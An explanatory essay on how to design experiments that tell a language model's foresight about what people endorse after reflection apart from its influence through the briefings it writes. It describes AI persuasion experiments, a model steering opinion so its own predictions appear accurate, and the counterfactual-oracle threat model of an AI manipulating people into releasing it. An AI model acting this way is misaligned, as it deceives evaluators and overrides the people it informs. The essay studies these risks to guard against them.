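# Experimental designs that separate a language model's foresight about reflective endorsement from its influence on it

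## How can a model make its own prediction about reflection come true?

Researchers use surveys to measure post-reflection endorsement, which is what a person supports after receiving information about a question and taking time to consider it. This can differ a good deal from the answer the same person gives to a pollster who calls unexpectedly. Some writers on artificial intelligence regard it as the better guide for AI systems whose decisions affect many people who disagree. They think an AI system should serve what people would support if they knew the relevant facts and had weighed them. In March 2023, Beth Barnes, Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author published *Aligned with who?*, a survey of 1,000 US participants on which values should go into smarter-than-human AI. They concluded that respondents may accept systems aligned to "reflection procedures", meaning processes for arriving at better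 values.

Informed reflection is slow and costs money, while a language model might predict in minutes what people would conclude. But if the same model also writes the information they reflect on, a correct prediction may mean either that the model foresaw their conclusion or that it led them to it.

### A proposal to simulate deliberation

Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) gave an early and fairly complete version of the idea. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, started from the mini-public, a small group of randomly selected citizens who learn about a policy question, discuss it and reach a decision. He wrote that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while an AI developer faces millions of value questions, some as small as whether a chatbot should refuse a particular joke. He wanted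 to approximate these groups much more cheaply without replacing them, so people would still take part in the important decisions.

In his procedure, the developer collects value questions, pays people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, and records the deliberation. It then trains a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, politics and moral convictions. To answer a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate with one another, and a vote or a negotiated compromise turns their conclusions into one answer. The proposal's subtitle on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, is "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". Coherent extrapolated volition, an older and more ambitious idea, is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to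 the people they wish to be.

Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, studied language models that stand in for individuals in a group decision. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that such projects generally work by predicting a person's judgments on policy propositions. *The case for using generative AI to run deliberation simulations* (2026) recommends simulated deliberation to support human judgment when policy consultation is under time pressure.

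In Leike's second step, AI helps the human deliberators inform themselves. He wanted AI to do as much of the cognitive labour as possible and people to concentrate on the values. An AI system would research the issue and write a Wikipedia-style account of it, as neutral as possible, with the competing arguments and the scientific uncertainty. An AI assistant would answer the deliberators' questions. Leike listed three measures of whether the simulation works. The one closest to what he cared about, and the most expensive, was how well the simulated decision matched that of a real mini-public.

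AI output thus enters the comparison twice, as the simulated decision and as the briefing behind the real decision. (A briefing here is whatever information people receive to reflect on, whether a text or a conversation.) The proposal neither requires nor forbids using the same model for both, and a developer with one strong model would probably do so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* lists both summarising content and representing individual judgments among the uses that researchers have already explored. Leike raised a related problem when he asked how to help a person who knows nothing about a topic get started without pushing them onto a path that settles the final decision. But the robustness checks he suggested vary the simulated participants and the voting rule, not the author of the briefing.

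### The validation loop

In a hypothetical example, a city wants to know whether its residents would, on reflection, support a charge on cars that enter the centre. A researcher tests a model as follows.

1. The model predicts that 62% of residents will support the charge after reflection.
2. The model informs a sample of residents, by writing their briefing and answering their questions.
3. The residents consider what they have read and answer a survey. 61% support the charge.
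4. The researcher compares 61 with 62 and reports an error of one point.

That one-point error measures apparent accuracy, which is how closely the prediction matches the endorsement of people whom the predicting model itself informed. Suppose the city's librarians had written the briefing instead. If 61% of residents would still have supported the charge, the model had foresight. If only 50% would have, the model's briefing supplied the other eleven points, which are its influence relative to the librarians' briefing as the reference process. The fourth step gives the same result in both cases, and a larger sample would not distinguish them, because it only makes the 61% estimate more precise. Most real cases would probably be mixtures. A simple equation relates foresight to influence once an experiment measures the share of residents who support the charge when someone else informs them.

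A briefing can lean towards the model's prediction even if the model doesn't aim for that. Suppose the model's training text treats cleaner air as the main consideration in road pricing and seldom mentions the cost to night-shift workers. The model will then tend to predict that cleaner air wins people over, and its briefing will tend to give cleaner air the most room. The prediction and the survey result agree because the slant in the training text influenced both. Testing the model on fifty more questions would not reveal this if the same slant affected all of them.

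### Channels of influence

The most obvious way a model can make its prediction come true is through its choice of facts. Two pages on the congestion charge might hold twenty of the several hundred relevant facts, so the writer has to choose. Twenty true statements about asthma and bus speeds will give readers a different view of the charge than twenty true statements about shop takings and household budgets.

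That choice also leaves facts out, and omissions are harder to catch. A fact-checker can test every sentence in a briefing and find nothing wrong, even if the briefing never mentions that a neighbouring city tried the charge and dropped it. A reader who doesn't already know about that city will find nothing in the briefing to question.

Framing and order can influence a reader even when the content stays the same. The writer can call the payment a charge or a tax, state its cost per trip or per year, and open with the child who has asthma or the plumber who has a van. Some paragraph must come first, so a writer cannot avoid this influence by deciding to be neutral, though a careful writer can reduce it.

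In a conversation, the model can also answer each of a resident's objections as it comes up. Two residents may therefore come away with quite different briefings, and no editor can inspect either in advance.

The last channel is announcing the prediction itself, which can influence people even without a briefing. If residents hear that "after reflection, 62% of people like you support the charge", some may take the figure as evidence about the merits, and some may prefer to side with the majority. Others may resist being told what they will think, so an announcement can also make a prediction false. Leike's scheme would make such announcements routine. He imagined a button that ChatGPT users could press to contest an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public, and the user could then read its whole deliberation and result. This would interfere with a test of the model only if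 those readers were later among the people whose reflection the researcher measures.

A model can move opinion through any of these channels without a false statement and without anything that deserves the name of intent.

### How strongly information from a model moves opinion

People who choose to discuss road pricing with a chatbot differ from people who do not, so comparing the two groups' opinions would mix the effect of the discussion with differences that existed beforehand. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide which participants enter each condition, or arm, of the experiment. The arms then differ at the outset only by chance, and the researcher can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. A control group is an arm that goes through the same steps without the element being studied. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a news story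 or answering the same question twice, does not contribute to the difference between them. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), for example, control participants chatted with an AI model about travel, so that merely using a chatbot could not explain the result.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the conversational channel. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK for three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after talking with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular side using one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. They measured the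 effect as the difference in average opinion afterwards between participants who had such a conversation and a control group that did not.

| Condition | Shift towards the model's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible | 8.3 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 10.6 |
| Average condition | 9.4 |
| Most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training | 15.9 |
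| The same combinations, among participants who began opposed | 26.5 |

These are shifts in average agreement, not in the share of people who support a policy. Still, they are large for conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift from conversations with GPT-4o remained.

Written briefings also shift opinion, though less than conversation does. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a model instead of having a conversation. Conversation moved opinion by 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5, reported as advantages of 41% and 52%. Those figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points.

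The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The instruction to supply facts and evidence did best of the eight strategies, while moral reframing (fitting the argument to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing) did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the density of such claims explains 44% of the variation in effect between conditions. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may change other things about a conversation. The estimated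 correlation between claims and persuasion is also imprecise, at 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

A search-enabled model, which the researchers checked against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The more persuasive set-ups were less accurate. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But the inaccurate claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. In one arm, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, which raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points and produced no significant gain in persuasion (the estimate was slightly negative). Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. A briefing that contains only true statements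 could therefore probably still change opinion a good deal, so fact-checking a model's briefings would not be enough to rule out influence.

In one part of these experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's belief. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the predictor picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source Llama models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. A developer who rewarded a model for apparent accuracy might accidentally get something similar, because a prediction that came true through the influence of the model's briefing would score as well as one that would have come true without it.

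These results don't give the size of the effect in a validation loop, because the researchers told the models to persuade and a developer would ask for neutrality. The 9.4 points show how much influence a model can have when it tries to persuade. Influence seems smaller without that instruction, but the models that Hewitt and colleagues tested as mere discussion partners still shifted participants' views. The evidence also goes beyond comparisons with silence or a short text, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares models with skilled human persuaders.

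### Reflection organised by people

The best-developed way to have people reflect without a model is the deliberative poll. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. In the procedure Hewitt and colleagues describe, the organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens about a set of policy proposals, then give them balanced, carefully vetted educational materials. The participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups and question experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey again, and their second answers are the poll's measure of post-reflection endorsement.

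Average opinion often moves substantially between the two surveys, and participants learn measurably more about the subject. The parties can also move closer together on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic ones tied to identity. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run more than 150 of these polls. Four of the largest in the US, held between 2019 and 2023, had 393 to 962 participants each and covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform and the behaviour of AI chatbots.

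A deliberative poll influences its participants too. The organisers choose the materials and the experts, and different choices might have produced a different result. But the participants hear from competing experts and from fellow citizens who disagree with them, and the organisers usually have no forecast of their own that the second survey would test.

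## What must an experiment measure to tell foresight from influence?

The validation loop lacks one number, the share of residents who would support the congestion charge if someone other than the model informed them.

### Three quantities and one identity

Take one survey question and one population, and let

- P be the percentage who will endorse the policy after reflection, according to the model's prediction,
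- H be the percentage who endorse it after the reference process informs them, and
- M be the percentage who endorse it after the model's briefing informs them.

The apparent error is P − M, which is all that the validation loop reports. The foresight error is P − H, and the influence of the model's briefing is M − H. Subtracting H and adding it back leaves the apparent error unchanged:

P − M = (P − H) + (H − M) = (P − H) − (M − H)

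Apparent error equals foresight error minus influence. This holds for any three numbers, so it doesn't depend on how briefings work and no experiment could refute it. But it shows that the loop is missing a measurement, because P − M alone gives one equation with two unknowns. If foresight error and influence are equal, they cancel and the model looks perfect, however large they are.

The numbers below are invented. The model predicts 62% in every row.

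| Invented case | H | M | Apparent error (P − M) | Foresight error (P − H) | Influence (M − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor foresight, hidden by influence | 48 | 61 | +1 | +14 | +13 |
| Good foresight | 61 | 61 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Influence towards the prediction from above | 70 | 61 | +1 | −8 | −9 |
| Good foresight that validation would reject | 62 | 75 | −13 | 0 | +13 |

When M is 61%, the city reports an error of one point whether H is 48%, 61% or 70%. If H is 48%, the charge would have fallen short of a majority after the librarians' briefing, and the model's briefing produced the majority that the model had predicted. If H is 61%, the prediction was good and the model's briefing made no difference on average. If H is 70%, the model underestimated support, and its briefing lowered support by nine points, to just below the prediction. A briefing can therefore make a prediction more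 accurate by making a policy less popular.

When H is 62% and M is 75%, a prediction of 62% is exactly right, but ordinary validation would show a 13-point error, and the city might discard a good predictor. Worse, it might adjust the model until it predicts 75%, which would reduce the apparent error to zero but raise the foresight error to 13 points. A better fix is to leave the predictor unchanged and have someone else write the briefing.

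Medicine has a similar problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though such tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Those patients then die even sooner than they would have with treatment, but the model still separates short survivors from long ones very well, so the deployment would look like a success to anyone who checked only accuracy. The paper also shows that a model whose predictions match outcomes both before and after deployment has changed nothing, which makes it useless for choosing treatments. For a prediction about reflection, such a match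 would be desirable, because if P equals both H and M, the briefing had no net influence.

The researcher also has to specify which outcome the model should predict. A model assigned to write the briefing might reasonably answer 75%, which would be a good prediction of M but a poor one of H. Asking for a separate prediction for each arm removes the ambiguity. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a formal reason to prefer separate predictions, which is that a forecast conditional on how people respond to it cannot change its own target through that response.

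### Why H needs its own group of people

H and M describe the same residents under two different briefings. A resident who reads the model's briefing gives an answer that counts towards M, and nobody learns what she would have answered after the librarians' briefing. Statisticians call the answers she would give under each briefing her potential outcomes. Y(M) is her answer after the model's briefing and Y(H) is her answer after the librarians' briefing, with 1 for support and 0 for anything else. The model's influence on her is Y(M) − Y(H).

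*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the impossibility of observing the same person's outcomes under two alternative treatments. In one of its examples, a fourth-grade child can spend the year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. A test at the end of the year gives the child's score under the programme they took, but not the score they would have had under the other.

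The statistical way around this is to give up on the individual and estimate an average. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages:

average of [Y(M) − Y(H)] = average of Y(M) − average of Y(H) = M − H (as proportions)

The two averages on the right can come from different people. If readers are randomly assigned, the average answer from the librarians' readers estimates what the model's readers would have said, on average, after the librarians' briefing. The estimate can still be wrong if the briefing affects who finishes the study. For example, if the model's briefing annoys opponents of the charge and they drop out before the survey, M rises even though nobody has changed their mind.

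None of the easier substitutes for a second group gives H. A researcher could give every resident both briefings in turn. Holland allows this when the first exposure has no lasting effect, as with flicking a light switch off and on, but residents would still know what the first briefing said when they read the second. A survey before the briefing measures what people think without the information, so it doesn't give H either. Asking people whether the model changed their minds doesn't help much. About 44% of the participants who discussed policy with a model in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment reported that it had, but we can't infer from that percentage what the same people would have concluded from another source.

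An average can also hide changes in individual opinions. M − H may be zero even though the briefing affected many people, if it makes supporters keener and opponents more hostile, or wins over as many residents as it loses. Hewitt and colleagues found a hint of this in the spread of opinion, which widened by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale after conversations with models but had narrowed by 0.13 in the original deliberative polls. The widening was not significantly greater than in the control group, so it may have had little to do with the policy discussion. The average is the right measure for checking P, which is itself a population figure, but it is not enough to show that a briefing influenced nobody.

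### No briefing is neutral

Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. A briefing on a congestion charge therefore has an influence only in comparison with some other way of informing people, or with not informing them. If the comparison could be a neutral briefing, any difference between M and H would be the model's distortion.

Nobody can write a neutral account, because the writer has to choose among the facts, and people who disagree about the charge disagree about which facts matter most. Giving each side equal space doesn't solve this. Someone still has to decide how many sides there are, and equal space makes a side with little evidence look stronger than it is. Hewitt and colleagues concede that even the materials for a deliberative poll cannot come from a "view from nowhere".

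Withholding information also affects what an experiment measures, because residents arrive with beliefs from newspapers, campaigns and neighbours. If half of them wrongly believe that the charge applies at night, an experiment that doesn't correct them measures those residents' opinion of a different charge from the one proposed.

So influence can mean the difference between two processes that the researcher describes in enough detail for someone else to repeat, but it can't mean departure from neutrality. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) defines influence this way in a proposal for limiting how far AI systems may shift people's preferences. It measures a system's influence as the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. The baseline might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another,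 and Kanwal and Tran regard the choice as partly normative.

### Three candidates for the reference process

Suppose again that P is 62% and M is 61%. The values of H in this table are also invented.

| Reference process | H | Foresight error | Influence | What the influence figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection with no new information | 45 | +17 | +16 | Everything residents took from the model's briefing |
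| Librarians' briefing | 50 | +12 | +11 | The difference between two authors' briefings |
| Full deliberative process | 66 | −4 | −5 | Authorship, group discussion, expert answers and extra time |

If the reference group gets no new information, its residents think about the charge for as long as the others do and then answer the survey. Influence is then the total effect of the model's briefing, which counts a resident who learns a true and important fact the same as one who falls for a slanted description. A rule that kept this figure small would favour briefings that teach people nothing. Kanwal and Tran object similarly to a criterion that accepts an AI system's policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every standard in play. Inaction always passes, so the criterion would probably recommend inaction most of the time. A no-information reference is also a poor test of foresight,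 because the model's task was to predict what people endorse after they receive information.

The survey is itself an intervention, even for residents who receive nothing, because it makes them form a view. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference when asked for one, and that wording and question order affect the preference they form. All arms therefore need identical surveys.

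A briefing written by librarians makes a tighter comparison. If both briefings have the same length and format and residents spend the same time on them, the difference comes from what the librarians and the model wrote and how they wrote it. Influence then means the effect of replacing the librarians with the model. But the measured influence depends as much on the librarians as on the model, and a model that only explained the charge more clearly would also have some influence.

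*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this dependence. It reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had instructed to favour one option. The control group read static cards that also favoured one option. In the health experiments, people who talked with a model that had a goal but no instruction to manipulate were less likely than the card readers to strengthen their belief in the favoured supplement. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be partly because the health cards were more effective than the cards on policy or finance, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from a focus group. A negative influence can therefore reflect a strong reference rather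 than a model that put people off. The researchers also suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made its conversation duller, and participants did rate it as more repetitive on those topics.

Leike wanted a model to predict the decision of a real mini-public, and a full deliberative process comes closest to that. But it isolates the effect of the model's briefing poorly, because the five-point gap between M and H could equally come from the discussion, the experts or the extra time. A city could isolate the briefing by running the deliberation twice, giving a random half of the participants vetted materials and the other half the model's, though this would be expensive. Reusing old polls is cheaper, but the relevant facts may have changed since. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on immigration, among others, for this reason.

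The table shows that foresight also depends on the reference, since the same prediction is off by 17, 12 or 4 points. A sceptic could conclude that there is no fact about what residents would support on reflection, only facts about what they support after particular procedures, and this seems largely right. Where reasonable procedures lead to very different answers, "what people would endorse on reflection" has no single value to predict. But an experiment can still test a prediction about a named procedure, such as "62% after reading the librarians' two pages and thinking about them for a day".

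The reference should probably be whatever the prediction will replace. If a developer wants to skip mini-publics, H should come from mini-publics. If the only worry is that the model's authorship produced the result, a careful human-written briefing costs less and is easier to interpret. The researcher should choose the reference before seeing the data. A researcher who chose afterwards between 45, 50 and 66 would be tempted to pick the deliberative process and report a foresight error of four points.

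### Influence is not the same as manipulation

If influence is only a difference between two processes, a nonzero value is not evidence of wrongdoing. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence.

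Manipulation and ordinary argument can produce shifts of similar size. In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies when researchers had told the persuading model to use them, and in 8.8% when they had only given it a side to argue for. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs about policy. Participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to move towards the model's side, although this is a correlation and may reflect the sort of conversation in which such appeals came up. M − H therefore doesn't measure manipulation, which researchers can find only by reading the briefings and conversations.

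Some influence is also nearly unavoidable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most real-world AI systems will affect their users' preferences, whether or not the developers intend it. An experiment that failed every model with a nonzero M − H would therefore fail nearly all of them.

### Influence towards the prediction

Validation becomes self-confirming when influence brings endorsement closer to P. The reduction in absolute error, |P − H| − |P − M|, measures this effect. With P at 62%, the reduction is 13 points when H is 48% and M is 61%, and 7 points when H is 70% and M is 61%. It is −13 points when H is 62% and M is 75%, because the briefing moved people away from a correct prediction. The influence in this last case is as large as in the first, but it makes the model look worse than it is.

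*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a formula for a probability that drifts towards a forecast, which carries over to briefings:

M = αP + (1 − α)H

Here α is 0 if endorsement does not drift and 1 if it ends up exactly at the prediction. Substituting this into the apparent error gives P − M = (1 − α)(P − H). If α is 0.9, a model that is wrong by 20 points appears to be wrong by two. The paper also models the opposite effect, where an extreme forecast makes the outcome less certain, for example because supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. Under its formula, a 90% forecast that would otherwise have been exactly right lowers the true probability to about 64%.

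Researchers call predictions that change their own targets "performative". In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split a deployed model's error much as the identity above does. The error after deployment equals the error on the existing population plus the change in error caused by the model's effect on that population. They call reducing the existing error "learning" and moving the population "steering", and note that a model can score well by either. In the congestion charge example with H at 48%, the apparent error of one point is the 14-point error on the existing population minus the 13 points removed by steering. Their steering term measures only influence towards or away from the prediction, whereas M − H measures any movement.

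In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome responds to a published prediction without jumps, at least one prediction will come true after it is published. That prediction may differ from what would have happened if the forecaster had published nothing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that it is always possible to efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still match them. A close match between P and M is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it looks.

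A single question cannot show that a model influences people towards its prediction. A model that favours clean-air policies will raise support for all of them, and where P is above H, this looks like influence towards the prediction. Where the model underestimates support, the same push moves endorsement away from P. To distinguish a general slant from influence that follows the predictions, a researcher needs some questions with P above H and some with P below it. The researcher also needs a statistical test that allows for chance error in H, because that error affects both the foresight error and the influence.

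## What does recording and hiding the prediction achieve?

The equations so far treat P as a fixed number, but a researcher can often decide after the survey what a model predicted. Suppose the model writes that about three in five residents would back the congestion charge, and the survey then finds 61% in favour, 24% against and 15% undecided. The researcher can report an error of one point. But a researcher who wanted the model to fail could leave out the undecided residents, which raises support to 72%, and report an error of 12 points.

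A sealed prediction removes this freedom. The researcher records it before the data exist and hides it from the participants and from whoever writes the briefings.

### What the researcher fixes in advance

The record has to include the exact wording of the survey question and how undecided answers will be treated. It also has to specify the reference process and the population, since all adult residents may answer differently from registered voters. It should include the model version, the prompt and the number of runs, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Otherwise a researcher could seal forty predictions from forty prompts and later reveal only the closest one.

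The record should also include the scoring rule, because the best prediction can depend on it. Suppose the model's evidence gives a 60% chance that support will be 45% and a 40% chance that it will be 70%, so the expected value is 55%. Under squared error, 55 is the best report, with an expected penalty of 150 compared with 250 for a report of 45. Under absolute error, 45 is better, with an expected penalty of 10 compared with 12. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its expectation; squared error is the usual example of such a rule.

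The researcher then gives the record to a third party with no part in the experiment, such as a public registry, or publishes a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file but nobody can turn back into the file. A participant could still find the prediction by computing the code for each of the 101 whole percentages and seeing which one matches, unless the file also contains a long string of random characters.

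The holder releases the record after the survey has closed and the analyst has decided which responses to exclude. An analyst who knew the model had predicted 62% might look harder for inattentive respondents to drop if the first estimate were 57%.

Recording the prediction before the data exist also rules out recall. If a researcher asks a language model about a deliberative poll from 2019, the published result may be in the model's training text, so a correct answer would be weak evidence of foresight.

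### What happens when people see a prediction

Hiding the prediction keeps people from reacting to it. Some of the best evidence that they would react comes from recommender systems, which predict how many stars a person will give a film or programme and often display that prediction. Researchers can raise or lower the displayed number and see whether the person's own rating moves in the same direction.

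*Is seeing believing?* (2003) reports an early test of this kind. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues describe its design in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. People re-rated films they had rated before. When they saw no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with the old ones. When they saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below their old rating, their new ratings tended to shift in the same direction.

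Those people were rating films from memory, and memories may be easier to shift than fresh impressions. Adomavicius and colleagues therefore had participants watch something new. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Some saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5, supposedly from a recommender system, and a control group saw none. Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, the average rating was 3.48 for those shown 4.5 and 2.78 for those shown 1.5. The control group's average was 3.22.

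Showing the number after the episode, just before the rating, had a similar effect (3.43 compared with 2.88). The number therefore probably influences people as they form their answer, so a prediction has to stay hidden until residents complete the survey, not just until they finish reading.

In another pair of groups, the researchers described the system as being in an early stage of development. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.25 points instead of 0.70, and no longer significant. People may discount a prediction from a source they don't trust much. But each group had only about 30 people, which gives each gap a standard error of about a quarter of a point, so the drop could also be due to chance.

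The other two experiments used real predictions. In one, 197 people each watched a programme that a working recommender system had picked for them. In the other, 61 people rated jokes, and each saw many predictions, some of them altered. The table gives the average rating minus the system's original prediction.

| Prediction on the screen | TV programmes | Jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by 1.5 points | +0.40 | +0.53 |
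| Unaltered | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Lowered by 1.5 points | −0.12 | −0.53 |
| None | +0.14 | −0.04 |

For jokes, each point of alteration moved ratings by 0.35 points on average, and the relationship was nearly linear. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, a 2013 journal article on three such experiments, also describes the effect as continuous and linear.

For TV programmes, average ratings were almost the same with the unaltered prediction as with no prediction. This fits the drift formula M = αP + (1 − α)H, under which announcing a correct prediction changes nothing. The joke experiment fits less well, but its control jokes always came last, after 90 others, so the comparison with "none" is confounded by order.

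Supporting a road charge is very different from liking a joke, because people can argue about the charge and it costs some of them money. The 0.35 therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for policy questions, but the same design can be used to study them. After the librarians' briefing, a researcher could randomly assign residents to see the true prediction, an altered one or none, and compare the groups' answers.

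A prediction can also come true by influencing people other than those it describes. For *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid intellectual progress. The researchers had actually chosen the pupils at random, so any later advantage had to come from the teachers' expectations or from chance.

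People have often cited the study as proof that expectations are powerful. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a chapter by the psychologist Lee Jussim, argues that even at face value the study found only weak and fleeting effects, and that the claim about IQ is weakly established at best. Reviews of the wider research report average effects from about 0.1 to 0.7 standard deviations. Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of studies in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are typically small, with possible exceptions among pupils from stigmatised groups. Jussim and Harber also think that teachers' expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they fulfil themselves, so most of the match between expectations and results may be foresight.

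Even a small effect is worth preventing when doing so takes little effort. The researcher should hide the prediction from the residents and from the moderators and experts who talk with them.

### What sealing leaves in place

Sealing the prediction doesn't stop a briefing from leading people to it. If the same model makes the prediction and writes the briefing, it can produce much the same number again while writing, without seeing the sealed record. Even if it doesn't, a single slant in its training text can affect both the prediction and the briefing.

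The invented figures below use the earlier case in which the model predicts 62%, and residents reach 50% after the librarians' briefing and 61% after the model's. For illustration, they also use 0.35, the value from the joke experiment, as the strength of the announcement effect.

| Who informed the residents | Support, prediction sealed | Support, prediction announced |
|---|---|---|
| Librarians | 50 | 54 |
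| The model | 61 | 61 |

Sealing the prediction removes a four-point announcement effect among the librarians' readers. It makes no visible difference among the model's readers, because the briefing has already brought them to within a point of the prediction. A researcher who compared sealed and announced predictions only in the model's arm would find no difference and might conclude that nothing had pushed residents towards 62%. The 11-point gap between 50% and 61% appears only when someone other than the model informs some of the residents.

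### Scoring only the answers that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a way to stop a predictor from gaining anything by influencing its readers. Their predictor is an oracle, an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. They assumed, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would manipulate people into releasing it.

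In their counterfactual oracle, the system answers a question about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated process waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward for an answer o is therefore

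R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Only erased answers count, so the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given an erasure. That value doesn't depend on o, because nobody saw o. The oracle ends up predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. When investors and consumers could read the prediction, a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network trained only on erased cases, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on public predictions.

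A network trained on the public cases could have learned to predict 10.5 for the same company. This prediction would come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. An evaluator who saw only public predictions would therefore prefer a network that inflated the company's profit by 75% to one that predicted the 6 it would have earned without the prediction's influence.

To use erasure with briefings, the city has to withhold both the model's prediction and its briefing from residents on the questions it scores. If it hid only the prediction, the model's best answer would be M, and the model could still gain by writing a briefing that made M easier to predict. Suppose the model supplies a prediction and a briefing for each of 200 policy questions. The city then draws 20 questions at random, throws those briefings away unread, has librarians inform the residents instead, and scores the model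 on those 20 alone. If the result on one of them is 50%, a prediction of 62% has a squared error of 144, however well the discarded briefing would have worked. The model's best answer is therefore its expectation of H.

Erasure has to be thorough for this to work. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what happens after people read the second one's answer. If the librarians ask another language model to draft their briefing, or residents look up the charge with a chatbot, the target of the prediction changes in the same way. The city must also measure the outcome in the erased cases. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking the oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure.

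*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams the causal paths behind this argument. Under ordinary scoring, a path can run from the answer through the world to the score. For example, if people trust a system that predicts a share price of zero, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system gets full reward. The counterfactual oracle's reward comes from a world in which nobody reads the answer, so this path disappears.

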